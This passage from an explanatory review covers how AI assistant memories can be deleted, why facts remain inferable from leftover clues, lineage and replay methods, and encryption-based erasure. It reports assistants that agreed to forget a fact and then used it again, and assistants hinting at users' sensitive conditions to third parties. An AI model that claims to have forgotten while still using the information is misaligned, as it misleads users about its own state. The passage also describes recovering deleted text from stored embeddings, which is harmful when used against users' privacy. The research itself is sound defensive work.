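| Order in time | An offer, a revision and a withdrawal show what now holds | 3.2 messages | 58% |

Relation chains were the hardest to forget, although they need the fewest deletions. Their clues name the right people and firms but use few of the words in the request, so a search for similar text ranks them low. They also looked the most forgotten, because once the disclosure was gone, the assistant's own search led to the right answer for only 18% of relation chains, compared with 61% to 77% for the other kinds. Maya's clues are hard to find by search for the same reason, since a request about epilepsy shares few words with a note about driving.

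The recovery rate for aggregation is low partly because the model makes arithmetic errors. Once the memory that states a total is deleted, the model has to add up the amounts itself, and it sometimes gets the sum wrong. A more accurate model would recover more.

The clean-up failed mainly because the search missed many of the clues. Its top twenty results contained only about half of a secret's clues. Deleting too few messages and choosing badly among the candidates mattered less. Zhang and colleagues repeated the test on 144 of the secrets with different settings. Deleting all twenty candidates instead of ten lowered the recoverable share by at most 6.5 points, while letting the model choose its ten deletions from sixty candidates instead of twenty lowered it by 12.5 to 23.9 points. For DeepSeek with search over single messages, the wider search also deleted one fewer irrelevant message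 per secret, whereas doubling the deletions removed ten more irrelevant messages and lowered the recoverable share by only 1.4 points.

In the Arden example, the search ranked the seven clues 3rd, 14th, 22nd, 36th, 45th, 53rd and 141st, mixed in with unrelated memories such as a booking at the Arden Hotel. When given twenty candidates, the model deleted the contract and the filing, but these support different links, so neither link was broken. With thirty, it could have broken a link by also deleting the note about Ravi, but it kept the note, presumably because it looks like a routine record of a hire. The model deleted both the dinner and the anniversary booking only when given fifty candidates, and the secret could then no longer be worked out.

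Across all these settings, the share of secrets still recoverable fell by about 13 points for each clue removed:

$$\text{residual recovery (\%)} \approx 13\,(8.2 - k),$$

where $k$ is the average number of clues deleted per secret. The line reaches zero at 8.2, which is practically all of them, although three would do if they were the right three. These methods delete clues without knowing which ones complete a cut. Partial success is worth little as well. With sixty candidates, the model broke 92% to 93% of the sufficient sets in two of the designs, and 31% to 40% of the secrets remained recoverable, since one intact set is enough.

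These findings concern a single search that uses the user's own request. A search that followed names from record to record might have found the Arden clues, which all mention someone or something in the request, but the researchers didn't test one.

### How far the census comparison goes

A cut works like complementary suppression, in which an agency withholds harmless figures to protect a sensitive one. In the earlier table of towns and trades, the figures in each subtraction that reveals the twelve brewers in North form a sufficient set. Every such subtraction uses at least one of the 30, the 25 and the 8, so also withholding those three figures blocks them all. If the agency withholds only the 12, readers can still work it out by subtraction, just as a fact may still be worked out from other memories when an assistant deletes only the disclosure.

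In a table, though, arithmetic determines every way to work out a hidden figure, so software can check the published totals and prove that they don't reveal it. No comparable procedure lists every way to infer a deleted fact from a person's memories. Zhang and colleagues had to write their list by hand and use a model to check that it was complete. When they removed the disclosure and the listed clues and gave Qwen3.8-Flash the rest of the conversation, it recovered no secrets. That is good evidence about one model on conversations built for the purpose, but nobody will list the clues in Maya's conversations.

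Whether a deleted fact can be worked out also depends on what the reader already knows. A memory that mentions lamotrigine is a clue only to a reader who knows what the drug treats. The totals in a table, by contrast, narrow a hidden figure to the same range for every reader who has no outside facts about the firms. A language model has many outside facts, and its successor will have more and combine them better, so deleting enough memories to hide a fact from this year's model may not hide it from next year's.

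Finally, memories seldom prove a deleted fact. Subtraction gives exactly 12, and the attackers of the 2010 census could tell from the tables alone when only one solution fitted. Maya's clues give only a probability, such as 72%, that nobody can calculate properly. The model trying to recover a fact can also make mistakes, so its failure is weaker evidence that the fact is unrecoverable than an unsolvable set of equations would be.

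### Clues in pictures

Assistants increasingly keep photos too. In *MEMLEAK*, Wang and Zhang (2026) tested whether a model that reads images could recover deleted facts from pictures the user had stored with other facts. They invented 38 people with twenty facts each and generated images to match the facts. For each of 300 facts, they deleted the text and every image filed under it, then showed the model the same person's remaining images and asked about the deleted fact.

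The model recovered 36 of the 300 deleted facts (12%). It recovered none when given no images, and one when given other people's images. One user had deleted a preference for diving in warm tropical water, and the model worked it out from three of the seven remaining images, which showed a dive watch, a coral reef and a tropical coastline.

The person's remaining facts, given as text without any images, revealed 55 of the 300 (18.3%). The two routes only partly overlap, as 17 of the 36 facts recovered from images couldn't be recovered from the text. Another model, GPT-4o, recovered 28 facts from the images, but only 16 were the same ones, so a check with one model misses some of what another would find. (Deleting every image that a model judged related to the fact lowered the rate to 2%, at the price of a fifth of the remaining images.)

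The people were invented, and the facts in a generated profile may fit together more neatly than those of a real life. The researchers repeated the test with real photographs and got 10.6%, so the result doesn't depend on generated pictures. But they found those photographs by searching a stock library for the text of each fact, so the test doesn't show how much somebody's own camera roll reveals.

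### Inference from ordinary text

MemCut's clues were planted, so its results don't show how often people leave such clues by accident. The best evidence comes from studies that use language models to guess personal facts from things people wrote for other reasons. *Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023), the first broad study of this kind, asked nine models to infer eight attributes, including age, income and place of birth, from 520 Reddit profiles. The best model's first guess was right about 85% of the time, at roughly a hundredth of the cost of human readers. In one example, a commenter complains about waiting for a "hook turn" at a junction, and GPT-4 concludes that they live in Melbourne, where drivers make that manoeuvre.

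The researchers in that study determined the correct answers by reading the profiles and searching the web, so 85% is the rate at which the model agreed with careful human readers. It excludes anything the humans couldn't work out. Removing names and places with standard anonymisation software did not stop the models, which also used phrasing and context.

For *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (Zaman and Garimella, 2026), 1,057 people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan donated their complete ChatGPT histories and filled in a survey. The researchers removed every message in which a user stated their age, gender, family role, religion or ethnicity, and asked an open model, Llama 3.3, to guess these traits from the remaining messages. They scored the guesses against the survey answers using F1, which combines the share of a group's members the model finds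 with the share of its guesses for that group that are right. A perfect score is 1.

| Attribute | Always guessing the most common answer | Llama 3.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Country | 0.26 | 0.86 |
| Gender | 0.52 | 0.76 |
| Age bracket | 0.23 | 0.51 |

The country score is less surprising than it looks, because the filter did not target locations, so messages that mentioned a city or a currency could stay in. Gender is the better test. The model did much better than chance, but it relied heavily on stereotypes, tending to assume that people who asked technical questions were men. It recognised only half of the women. It also placed none of the 59 people aged 45 or over in the right age bracket. Wrong guesses can hurt people too. Someone who takes lamotrigine for bipolar disorder may not want their assistant, or anyone reading its files, to conclude that they have epilepsy.

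Health is easier to infer from conversations about health. In *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs* (Wang, Keedy and colleagues, 2026), one model played 240 people, based on real survey records, who talked to a chatbot about feeling low and treated personal details as private. From a single conversation, another model could infer 33% to 41% of the 21 attributes in a person's profile, and its first guess was right for 76.5% of those it inferred. Unsurprisingly, given the subject, all but one of the conversations revealed something sensitive about the person's mental health. Short conversations revealed about as much as long ones.

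*GraphProfiler* (Khan, He and colleagues, 2026) tested deletion with software that guesses attributes such as age and income from a person's posts and lists the posts that support each guess. For 30 people in each of two collections, the researchers took attributes the software had guessed correctly, deleted every post it had cited for them, rebuilt its records and asked again. It was still right 66% of the time on synthetic posts and 73% on real Reddit comments, where it had typically cited only about 3% of a person's posts. When they deleted the same number of random posts instead, it was right 81% and 88% of the time. The cited posts therefore mattered, but in most cases the remaining posts contained enough clues to replace them. This matches the MemCut result, but in text that nobody planted. Attributes like age and sex may be an extreme case, because they affect almost everything a person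 writes, and even a random guess at someone's sex is right half the time. A single diagnosis probably leaves fewer traces.

### Inferences the assistant makes itself

An assistant can also pass on these clues while running errands, to people who have no access to its memories. In *InferPriv*, Huang, Fu and colleagues (2026) gave five models the memories of invented users and had them answer routine messages, such as a travel coordinator's request for hotel preferences. A second model read only the reply and guessed what the sender might want to keep private. If the user has diabetes, an assistant may ask for a fridge for medical supplies and a low-sugar breakfast, and the coordinator can easily infer the condition.

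When instructed not to overshare, three of the models named the condition in under 1% of cases. The reader still identified it within three guesses in 25.2% of cases for GPT-6.1 Sol, 16.2% for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and 16.3% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. These figures count a case if any of five sampled replies revealed the condition. They exclude tasks for which the condition mattered and subtract the rate at which the reader made the same guess about a user without the sensitive records.

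In one variation, very close to Maya's situation, the researchers removed the name of the condition from the stored records and kept the rest. A tax record, for example, still listed insulin and glucose monitors but no longer mentioned type 1 diabetes. GPT-6.1 Sol's rate barely changed, from 25.2% to 25.3%, because the model made its arrangements from the remaining details.

An assistant also keeps collecting clues after a deletion. In *Disclosure Begets Disclosure*, Kaneko, Arai and Baldwin (2026) simulated 300 users, each with 80 sessions, and compared assistants that consulted their memory with assistants that didn't. More than a third of the replies from assistants with memory brought up something from an earlier session. Users mostly confirmed it or let it pass, and the assistant then recorded the exchange. By the later sessions, a model could infer more about these users than about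 those whose assistants didn't consult memory. If Maya's assistant asks in June whether she still takes the bus to work, her answer becomes another clue, so the deletion that was complete on 2 May is no longer complete.

Refusing to answer didn't help these users. The models refused more often when the truth was sensitive, for example when a user had a disability or no health insurance, and after a refusal a model's next guess leaned towards the sensitive answer. This made the guesses right more often for users with a sensitive fact to hide, and wrong more often for users without one.

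An assistant can also store its conclusions. *The Personalization Mirage* (2026) describes a pilot in which models started with three facts about an invented user and updated a profile over eight rounds of conversation. GPT-5.5 ended with an average of 125 inferred attributes, while the much smaller GPT-5.4-nano ended with 15. The pilot had only two users, its instructions told the models to keep earlier attributes, and the paper's main criticism is that models make up much of what they store. But a model that infers this many attributes could easily combine a neurology appointment with a lamotrigine reminder and record that Maya has epilepsy. That entry would have no link to the message she deleted, because the assistant would have derived it from the other two.

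## Can an agent find and delete everything derived from a message?

The extracted fact, the summary of 3 March and the profile entry all derive from the message that Maya deleted, unlike an entry that the assistant infers from other clues. Software can find all three, however they are worded, if it recorded the model's input when each was written. Ohrimenko built a system that uses this record, called the lineage, to delete everything derived from a message. Yao and colleagues built one that rewinds the agent to the point before the message and reruns it without the message.

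### Asking three assistants to forget

In August 2026 Ohrimenko tried to make three commercial assistants forget information. ChatGPT mentioned a fact in the exchange right after she asked it to forget that fact. Its users can delete a whole conversation or a saved memory, but not a single message within a conversation. Copilot, as described earlier, agreed to forget a fact and then used it again.

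Gemini lets users delete single messages. Ohrimenko told it "I live in Paris", then asked whether there was a river nearby, whether she could swim there and which museums to visit. She deleted her statement, the question about the river and Gemini's replies to both, which removed every mention of Paris. Gemini's answer about swimming in the Seine and its list of museums, headed by the Louvre, remained. She then asked for a job application paragraph that included a preferred city, and Gemini wrote that her preferred location was Paris.

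These are single demonstrations, so they don't show how often this happens. But the Gemini case shows why searching for the deleted fact is not enough. Neither remaining answer contains the word "Paris", yet Gemini could not have written either without "I live in Paris" in its context, the material a model receives along with a new message.

### Everything in the context is a parent

Ohrimenko's system, DeLLM, treats every message in the model's context as a parent of the reply, whether or not the model seems to have used it. The set of messages to delete along with a message $m$ is then

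$$\mathrm{Dep}(m) = \{m\} \cup \bigcup_{m' :\, m \in \mathrm{context}(m')} \mathrm{Dep}(m').$$

The definition refers to itself because a fact can pass through several replies. Suppose a chatbot sees only the last five messages, and message 1 is "I live in Paris." When the chatbot writes message 8, it sees only messages 3 to 7. But it wrote message 4 with message 1 in view, so message 4 may repeat that fact, and message 8 can then reveal where the user lives. A short context window therefore doesn't make an assistant forget. DeLLM would find message 8 by going from message 1 to message 4, then from 4 to 8.

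The rule deletes far too much when applied to an ordinary chatbot. Most chatbots include the latest exchange in the context, so each reply is derived from the one before it, and deleting one message means deleting every later reply in the conversation. A running summary that the model always sees has the same effect.

DeLLM avoids this by starting a fresh session for every message and giving the model only the new message and up to five of the most similar earlier ones, leaving out any with a cosine similarity of 0.25 or less. It then stores the reply with links to the messages in its context. These links take only a few numbers per reply. To delete something, DeLLM finds the messages that match the request, follows the links forward and removes everything it reaches.

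Here is an invented version of Maya's conversation on 3 March.

| Exchange | Maya's message | Earlier exchanges in the context | Reply descends from the diagnosis? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Asks for train times to Leeds | None | No |
| 2 | Asks for a hotel near the station | 1 | No |
| 3 | Says she has epilepsy, asks for a cake recipe for Sunday | None | Yes |
| 4 | Asks for the recipe in grams | 3 | Yes |
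| 5 | Asks for a restaurant near the hotel | 2 | No |
| 6 | Asks for a shopping list for the cake | 4 | Yes |

Deleting message 3 also removes the replies in exchanges 3, 4 and 6. If the assistant had sent the model the whole conversation every time, it would have to delete the restaurant suggestion too. Even with small contexts, Maya loses her recipe and shopping list. Ohrimenko considers storing each sentence of a message separately, which would preserve Maya's request for a cake but not the recipe, because both sentences were in the model's context when it wrote the recipe.

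### How well DeLLM forgot

Ohrimenko compared DeLLM with an assistant that keeps the whole conversation in its context and is told to remove things on request. In one test, 100 invented people each stated ten facts about themselves and asked the assistant to forget one. In the other, the assistant learned 440 facts about 22 fictional authors and had to forget the 40 about two of them. The table shows the share of questions about the forgotten facts that each system still answered correctly. An assistant with no memory serves as a baseline for how many answers a model can guess.

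| Test | Model | Whole conversation | DeLLM | No memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal facts | GPT-4.1 nano | 96% | 2.5% | 1% |
| Personal facts | GPT-5 nano | 98.5% | 2.5% | 1.7% |
| Fictional authors | GPT-4.1 nano | 70% | 27.5% | 32.5% |
| Fictional authors | GPT-5 nano | 95% | 37.5% | 35% |

DeLLM came close to the no-memory result every time. In the last row, the two differ by one question out of 40. The assistant that had the whole conversation hardly forgot anything, and with GPT-5 nano it answered more questions about the two authors after the request (95%) than before (89%). Ohrimenko suggests that the request repeated the fact and moved it closer to the question.

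DeLLM still answered nearly all the questions about personal facts it had not been asked to delete. Its small contexts somewhat reduced its accuracy on ordinary recall. In a set of 100 older conversations, it answered 79% of questions correctly with GPT-4.1 nano, compared with 84% for the model given the full context. With GPT-5 nano, the figures were 69% and 76%. On the longer material about the authors, it did better than the full context with both models, by 21 and 2 points.

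She also tested deletion by similarity alone on 20 of the invented people, removing every message close enough in meaning to the request. With a loose threshold, the assistant still answered 9% of the questions about deleted facts, and its accuracy on the other facts fell from 100% to 86%. This method matched DeLLM's forgetting only with an even looser threshold, which cut accuracy on the other facts to 25.8%.

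These tests left out some harder cases. Each request identified the message to delete, so the tests didn't show whether software can work out what "forget that I have epilepsy" refers to. In the tests by Xie and colleagues, most requests made in ordinary words never changed what the memory held. The questions put to DeLLM were also direct, with no attempt to coax the fact out, and no test covered a stolen disk. Ohrimenko suggests letting the software show users everything it is about to delete and ask for confirmation, which would help with vague requests.

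The lineage record also has to exist before the deletion. The 100 older conversations came with no information about what each writer had in view, so DeLLM could only delete the messages that matched. With similarity deletion at two thresholds, the assistant still answered 40% and 18% of the questions about the deleted material, compared with 13% for an assistant with no memory. An assistant that starts tracking lineage today has the same problem with every summary it has already written.

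### Running the agent again without the message

Deleting descendants leaves Maya without her recipe, which her twin, the assistant that never heard of her epilepsy, would still have given her. Yao and colleagues aim for the twin's exact state. They call this execution-state unlearning, and they describe the agent as a sequence of transitions. At each step $t$ the agent receives an input $o_t$, such as a user's message or the result of a tool call, and moves from its old state to a new one:

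$$R_t = F(R_{t-1}, o_t).$$

The state includes the conversation so far, the model's summaries and its unfinished plans. It also includes the KV cache, which stores numbers the model computes as it processes text so that it doesn't have to reprocess all the text for each new word.

Suppose the fact arrives at step $\tau$ of $T$. Up to step $\tau - 1$ the real agent and the twin have started from the same state and received the same inputs, so with the randomness fixed they are in the same state. The agent can reuse this shared prefix at no cost. From step $\tau$ on, every transition reads a state that the fact may have influenced, so the agent can't certify anything it made afterwards as clean. Nor has it stored any of the twin's later states. In the worst case it can reach the twin's final state only by starting from $R_{\tau-1}$ and taking the remaining steps again, one by one. That makes

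$$T - (\tau - 1) = T - \tau + 1$$

steps, and no exact method can manage with fewer.

Maya's conversation has $T = 6$ exchanges and she mentions her diagnosis in exchange $\tau = 3$, so the agent has to redo four exchanges, compared with six if it started from scratch. It cuts the KV cache back to the end of exchange 2 and reads message 3 again without the words about epilepsy. It then answers messages 4, 5 and 6 again, with Maya's wording unchanged. She gets a recipe, the recipe in grams and a shopping list, none of which can reflect her diagnosis.

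An agent that replays a booking should not book twice. The software reuses the recorded results of tool calls or reruns harmless tools on a saved copy of their environment. It simulates calls that would have real effects instead of running them.

Yao and colleagues tested whether repairs that take less work would be enough. They used 90 sessions in which an agent built on Llama 3.1 8B, an open model, had received and reused a piece of information. The second column shows the range across three kinds of task. The last column shows how much the agent's next tool call differed from the twin's, with 0 meaning identical.

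| What the software removes | Sessions in which the fact leaked | Distance from the twin |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 83–100% | 0.38 |
| The fact's own passage in the cache | 13–93% | 0.47 |
| The passage and everything derived from it | 0% | 0.23 |
| The same, followed by a replay | 0% | 0 |

Deleting only the passage from the cache fails because the model attended to it when computing the cached numbers that follow. It also damages the cache, and the agent then behaved less like the twin than if it had forgotten nothing. Removing everything derived from the passage stopped the leaks but left the agent without summaries and plans that the twin would have had. Only the replay matched the twin in both leakage and behavior. When the replayed agent and the twin sampled their words using the same random numbers, they produced identical text in all 450 trials.

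Replay also removed the leftover influence in the test mentioned earlier, in which agents kept acting on a revoked preference in 80% of episodes after losing its source text. The preference was to avoid one of two similar providers, and an agent that had never been given this preference still chose the other provider 32% of the time. The leftover influence therefore accounts for 48 of the 80 percentage points. After a replay, the rate was exactly 32%.

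A replay recomputed 133 tokens (roughly, words) on average, compared with 1,235 for a full restart. But half of the later work in these sessions was unrelated to the fact, and the software could identify that half and read it back in without rewriting it. The sessions also ran only twelve turns past the fact, whereas Maya asks for deletion sixty days after her message. At ten exchanges a day, the bound is about 600 steps.

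The bound is this high because it assumes that each step reads the agent's whole state, whereas DeLLM gives the model only small contexts. In Maya's conversation, the model wrote the restaurant suggestion without seeing anything derived from the diagnosis, so only the replies in exchanges 3, 4 and 6 need to be regenerated. Ohrimenko similarly proposes regenerating summaries from the remaining sources, but didn't test it. Both methods need the original messages, so they wouldn't work for an assistant like LightMem, which keeps only its own rewritten version.

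### Recording fewer parents

The software would have far less to delete if it recorded only the items the model actually used. Ameur and colleagues compared the two approaches when building Linera, their encrypted memory store. Their "sound" rule records everything in the writer's context, as DeLLM does, while their "attributed" rule records only the three items there whose embeddings are closest to the new memory.

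In the first test, 35 secrets, such as door codes, were planted in conversations, and a small model wrote the memory. After deletion under the attributed rule, no exact secret remained readable, but summaries still mentioned the topics of 3 of the 35. In a second test, with a larger model that read whole sessions, summaries still mentioned the topics of 13 of 71. Under the sound rule, nothing remained in either test, but it erased 526 items in the first test, compared with 56 under the attributed rule.

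The attributed rule fails when a secret makes up a small part of a long memory. Suppose the assistant writes a weekly summary from forty messages, and one clause mentions Maya's epilepsy. The three messages closest to the summary may all be about cakes and trains, so the software has no link from the diagnosis to the summary. Deleting the diagnosis then leaves the clause in place.

Asking the model to cite its sources has a similar weakness. *Memory Is a Derivation*, a 2026 study of how agents support what they store, warns that the citations a memory's writer supplies may cover only part of that memory's history. Logging the context doesn't require the model to judge which sources to cite. Ameur and colleagues added this logging to mem0 with about 140 lines of code, since the software only needs access to what goes into the prompt. The method fails if a tool reads the memory by another route.

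Zhao, Dai and colleagues (2026) found in *MEMOREPAIR* that even a few missing links do a lot of damage. After a deletion, their system, MemoRepair, takes every descendant out of use. It then rebuilds those it can from the remaining material, checks them, and restores only the ones that pass and whose own sources are back in use. The researchers removed a random share of the links before a repair and measured how many affected items stayed available.

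| Links missing | Affected items still in use |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0% |
| 0.5% | 8.6% |
| 1% | 17.7% |
| 2% | 34.2% |
| 5% | 61.8% |

The figures are close to $1 - (1-p)^{19}$, where $p$ is the share of missing links. This is what one would expect if finding an affected item typically required 19 links to all be present.

The zero in the first row follows from the design, because a system with a complete record withdraws everything on the list. The comparison with six existing memory systems, which left 70% to 94% of the affected items available, is more informative. MemoRepair was less successful at rebuilding items after deletions. It restored 22.4% of the items it tried to repair in a collection of tool-use records and 5.1% in a collection of long-running tasks. Trying every possible repair would have restored only 24.6% and 5.5%. Most of the items in the second collection needed the deleted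 record as an input, so they could not be rebuilt.

Chae, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *When Does a Memory Descendant Need Repair?*, reach what looks like the opposite conclusion, that half the lineage is enough. They studied corrections, using simulations in which an assistant received 24 facts about a supply chain, six of them wrong, and drew conclusions from them. When they corrected a wrong fact, they traced which conclusions needed changing. A language model had listed only the memories that materially supported each conclusion. In the deepest chains of reasoning, its list covered about 50% of the true descendants but still led to 95% to 100% of the conclusions that had become wrong. A random selection of the same number of links led to about two thirds of these.

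A conclusion can have more support than it needs. Suppose the assistant notes "don't book Maya a hire car", both because of her epilepsy diagnosis and because she has stopped driving. If the diagnosis turns out to be migraine, the note is still right, so the software doesn't need a link from the diagnosis to the note. It does need that link if Maya wants the diagnosis deleted, because the note may well mention epilepsy as the reason. By MemoRepair's standard, the language model's list would have left 44% to 45% of the descendants in use.

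### Which promise each method keeps

Cryptographers had already worked out what a service should promise when it deletes someone's data. Sanjam Garg, Shafi Goldwasser and Prashant Vasudevan published a definition in 2020 that compares two worlds. In the real one, a person sends data to a service and later asks for its deletion. In the silent one, the person never contacts the service. The service complies if nobody can tell the two worlds apart, even by examining both what the service has stored and everything that others have seen:

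$$(\text{service's state},\ \text{others' view})_{\text{real}} \approx (\text{service's state},\ \text{others' view})_{\text{silent}}.$$

Because the comparison includes what others have seen, the service mustn't reveal the data to anyone even before the deletion request. Aloni Cohen, Adam Smith, Marika Swanberg and Vasudevan object in *Control, Confidentiality, and the Right to be Forgotten* that this rules out social networks, which exist to show people's posts to others. They call the earlier definition deletion-as-confidentiality and propose deletion-as-control, which lets the service use the data freely until the person deletes it. After that, the service's state must be one it could have reached from everyone else's messages alone, with random choices that look like ordinary chance. Those messages are taken as they were actually sent, including any that the deleted data prompted.

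Both definitions concern a person who deletes everything, but they also apply to Maya's case if we treat her message of 3 March as the person and all the other messages as the rest of the world.

A replay comes close to deletion-as-control. It recreates the state the agent would have reached from the other messages and leaves those messages unchanged. Yao and colleagues' proof assumes that the randomness is fixed and that, after the fact arrived, the agent took no real-world actions the software can't undo. The proof covers only the agent's working state, so the system must also remove the diagnosis from its backups and from the input log used for the replay. Deletion-as-confidentiality requires more, and no later replay can satisfy it if the assistant told a hotel about Maya's epilepsy in April.

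DeLLM meets neither definition in full. It hides what the message said but not that it existed, because Maya's later questions remain without answers and the message numbers have gaps. It also lets the provider keep the deleted text on disk. However, it promises that nothing written with the message in view can influence a later reply. This is more than current products offer, and it is easier to check than a claim that an assistant has forgotten.

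| Method | Promise after deletion | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| DeLLM | The model never again receives the message or anything written with it in view | The software finds the right messages and has a complete record of contexts |
| Replay (Yao and colleagues) | The agent is in the state it would have reached without the fact | The original inputs still exist and the agent took no irreversible action |
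| MemoRepair | No affected item stays in use, and a few return in rebuilt form | The record of links is complete |
| ForgetAgent | Every layer of the memory drops the item, and the user gets a receipt | The provider's software behaves honestly afterwards |

Ameur and colleagues point out that systems like ForgetAgent (P. Singhal, 2026) delete logically, meaning that the software stops using an item but someone who later steals the files may still find it.

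### What a complete lineage can't reach

Ameur and colleagues proved that if the software records everything in the writer's context, nothing outside the closure of a deleted message depends on that message's content. They go through the memories in the order the assistant made them. The other source records don't depend on the message. A memory outside the closure has no parent inside it, so the model wrote it only from items that don't depend on the message, and the memory can't depend on the message either.

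The first step assumes that source records are independent, but in a real person's life they aren't. If Maya wrote on 15 April that her epilepsy nurse had called, that message would be a new source record with no parents, so the closure of the 3 March message wouldn't include it. The software can find every message that states the fact and delete all their closures together, but this again depends on a search, and one missed message leaves the fact, and everything derived from it, in the memory. Saleh and colleagues didn't need such a search for their closure test because they had planted the secrets themselves.

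Maya also writes some messages because of what the assistant tells her. Suppose that in March it asked whether she had had any seizures that week, and she answered "none". DeLLM deletes the question, because the model wrote it with the diagnosis in its context, but keeps the answer, because Maya wrote it herself. A replay also keeps the answer, although the twin would never have asked the question. Yao and colleagues list such human turns among the limits of their guarantee.

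Maya's three clues also remain, because they result from her epilepsy, not from her telling the assistant about it. A perfect lineage record would therefore have changed little in Zhang and colleagues' results.

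## Can encryption make deleted memories unreadable for good?

Suppose Maya's assistant has a complete lineage and stops using the 3 March message and everything made from it. The text may still be on a disk, where someone with the files could read it without the model. The provider can try to overwrite every copy, or it can encrypt everything from the start and destroy the right key when Maya asks for deletion.

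### What deletion leaves on the disk

Computers do not delete data securely by default, as Reardon, Basin and Capkun point out in *SoK*, a survey of secure deletion. When a program deletes a file or a database row, the system usually marks the space as free and leaves the old contents there until new data overwrites them.

Mem0 keeps some of its data in SQLite, a small database that runs inside other programs. According to SQLite's documentation, a setting that overwrites deleted content with zeros is normally off because the extra writing takes time. Turning it on cleans only ordinary tables, and SQLite's built-in text search may still hold traces of deleted text in its own tables.

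Mem0 also makes a copy by design. It records every change to a memory, and its developer reference page, *history memory*, lists fields for the memory's previous text and the conversation that led to the change. Ameur and colleagues read the code of version 2.2.1 and found that deleting a memory writes its old text into this history. They then gave mem0 six messages containing three secrets, searched for the secrets' topics and deleted every match. None of the remaining memories mentioned a secret, but all three were still in the files. Mem0's *Remove Memories Safely* recommends the delete function for legal erasure requests and tells developers to check the result by searching again, which would have missed the secrets in this test, or by looking at the dashboard or logs.

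Overwriting the files wouldn't guarantee that the data is gone either. Flash drives spread their writes over spare cells that ordinary commands can't reach. A user therefore can't be sure of overwriting every old copy, according to *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* (2025) from NIST, the US standards institute. Providers also often can't rewrite backups at all.

### Rebuilding text from leftover embeddings

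Many embedding databases use an HNSW index, a graph that links each embedding to its nearest neighbours. A search moves from neighbour to neighbour until it can't get any closer to the question. Removing an embedding would cut the paths that run through it, so the software marks it as deleted and hides it from the results, but still uses it to reach other embeddings.

Chakraborttii and colleagues, who read deleted embeddings straight from ChromaDB's files, also examined two other systems. FAISS, a search library, has no way to delete from this type of index. Weaviate's files grew from 52.5 to 55.4 megabytes after a deletion. The researchers couldn't read Weaviate's file format, so that growth is their only evidence that its deleted embeddings survive.

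Their attack uses Vec2Text, which works in two stages. One model makes a first guess at the text behind an embedding. A second model embeds the guess, compares the result with the target embedding and corrects the wording, and it can repeat this many times. A single correction gave 98% of the final quality at 31 milliseconds per record, so one graphics card could process a million deleted records in under nine hours.

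How much the attack recovered depended on the kind of text. For 98 Wikipedia passages about living people, it recovered 25.5% of the names and 46.4% of the places. For 1,000 invented patient records, it recovered 49.9% of the surnames and 28.0% of the diagnoses, but no dates of birth. It got the gender right 73.4% of the time, compared with about half for random guessing. When the researchers gave it random numbers in place of embeddings, it never produced a correct surname, so the surnames came from the embeddings. With 100 real intensive-care notes, the attack recovered almost nothing until the researchers retrained it on medical text.

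The researchers also scored how much of the original wording came back in the right order, from 0 to 1. A separate set of 500 deleted Wikipedia records scored 0.207. The researchers compare this with a score of zero for encrypted embeddings, but another of their tests gives a better baseline. When they added so much noise that an embedding had nothing left in common with the original, the score was 0.073, presumably because any two pieces of fluent English share some words. The leftover Wikipedia embeddings therefore scored roughly three times what chance would give. The invented patient records scored 0.085, so although the attack recovered half of the surnames, it missed most of the text around them.

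The noise test also bears on whether differential privacy could protect embeddings. The researchers conclude that noise reduces recovery without eliminating it, but even the weakest setting they tried ($\varepsilon = 100$) lowered the score to 0.083, which is close to chance. Noise fails because it damages search, which is the purpose of the index. At that setting, a search found only 56% of the nearest neighbours it should have found.

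These results probably understate the risk for an assistant's memory. Chakraborttii and colleagues' ready-made attack recovered almost nothing from embeddings made by OpenAI's software because it had been trained for a different embedding model. Elaasar and Lopes (2026), in *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, trained Vec2Text for OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, which took about two and a half days on five graphics cards. In a test on 800 health-related requests of 60 to 80 characters each, it rebuilt 47.4% word for word, ignoring capital letters. For embeddings from the French company Mistral, the figure was 31.6%. Many of the requests had stock openings such as "What are the symptoms of", which may have helped, and longer texts might be harder to rebuild. But the facts that memory software extracts are usually short sentences too.

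Attackers may not need the two and a half days. *Embedding Inference Attack* (2026) describes Zero2Text, an attack that needs no training and no leaked pairs of texts and embeddings. The attacker only needs to be able to send texts to the embedding model, which any paying customer of a commercial model can do.

### Destroying the key

Cryptographic erasure makes a deleted item unreadable without having to find every copy. The software encrypts each item before writing it anywhere, keeps the key separately, and destroys the key to delete the item. The encrypted text can stay on the disk, in the index and in every backup, since nobody can read it without the key. Keys are small (typically 32 bytes), so a provider can hold them in one well-guarded place. According to NIST, this may be the only workable method for cloud storage, because customers can't reach the physical drives.

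For erasure by destroying the encryption key, NIST requires that the software encrypt the data before storing it and that the operator destroy every copy of the key, including any in backups or held by a third party. The agency also warns that encryption software often stores its keys in ordinary files, where it is hard to be sure that all copies are gone.

Chakraborttii and colleagues propose a remedy called epoch key rotation, but it falls short on both conditions. An epoch is the period during which one user's data has the same key. When a user asks for a deletion, the software encrypts the embeddings, destroys the key and creates a new one for later data. This took 2.5 milliseconds for 500 embeddings, and Vec2Text then recovered nothing. But the embeddings had been readable on the disk until then, and NIST says not to rely on the method in that situation. The researchers acknowledge that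 anyone who copied the embeddings earlier can still turn them back into text. They also found that when their prototype deleted a key from SQLite, the key remained in the database's free space. They recommend keeping keys in dedicated hardware.

A system could meet all of NIST's conditions and still leave a record of Maya's epilepsy readable. Destroying the key to her 3 March message makes that message unreadable in every backup, but the extracted fact, the summary and the profile entry stay readable because they have their own keys. Ameur and colleagues tested this with the 35 secrets they had planted in conversations and then deleted. After ordinary deletion, all 35 were still in the raw bytes of the files, while none were when each item had its own key. Even with those keys, 14 secrets remained word for word in memories that the model had written, and 22 leaked in some form. The results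 were the same with per-epoch keys.

### Keys made from other keys

In Linera, the encrypted memory store that Ameur and colleagues built, the key to a derived memory depends on the keys to its parents. Once a parent's key is gone, nobody can compute the key of any memory derived from it.

The keys of source records come from a puncturable pseudorandom function, which computes a practically unlimited number of random-looking keys from one small secret and lets the software give up the ability to compute any chosen key. The function arranges random numbers, called seeds, in a family tree. Hashing a seed in two different ways gives its left and right children, and nobody can work back from a child to its parent. The eight seeds three levels below the first can serve as the keys to eight records numbered 000 to 111, where 0 means left and 1 means right. The software stores only the first seed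 and recomputes the others when it needs them.

To forget record 010, the software throws away the first seed and keeps three others instead:

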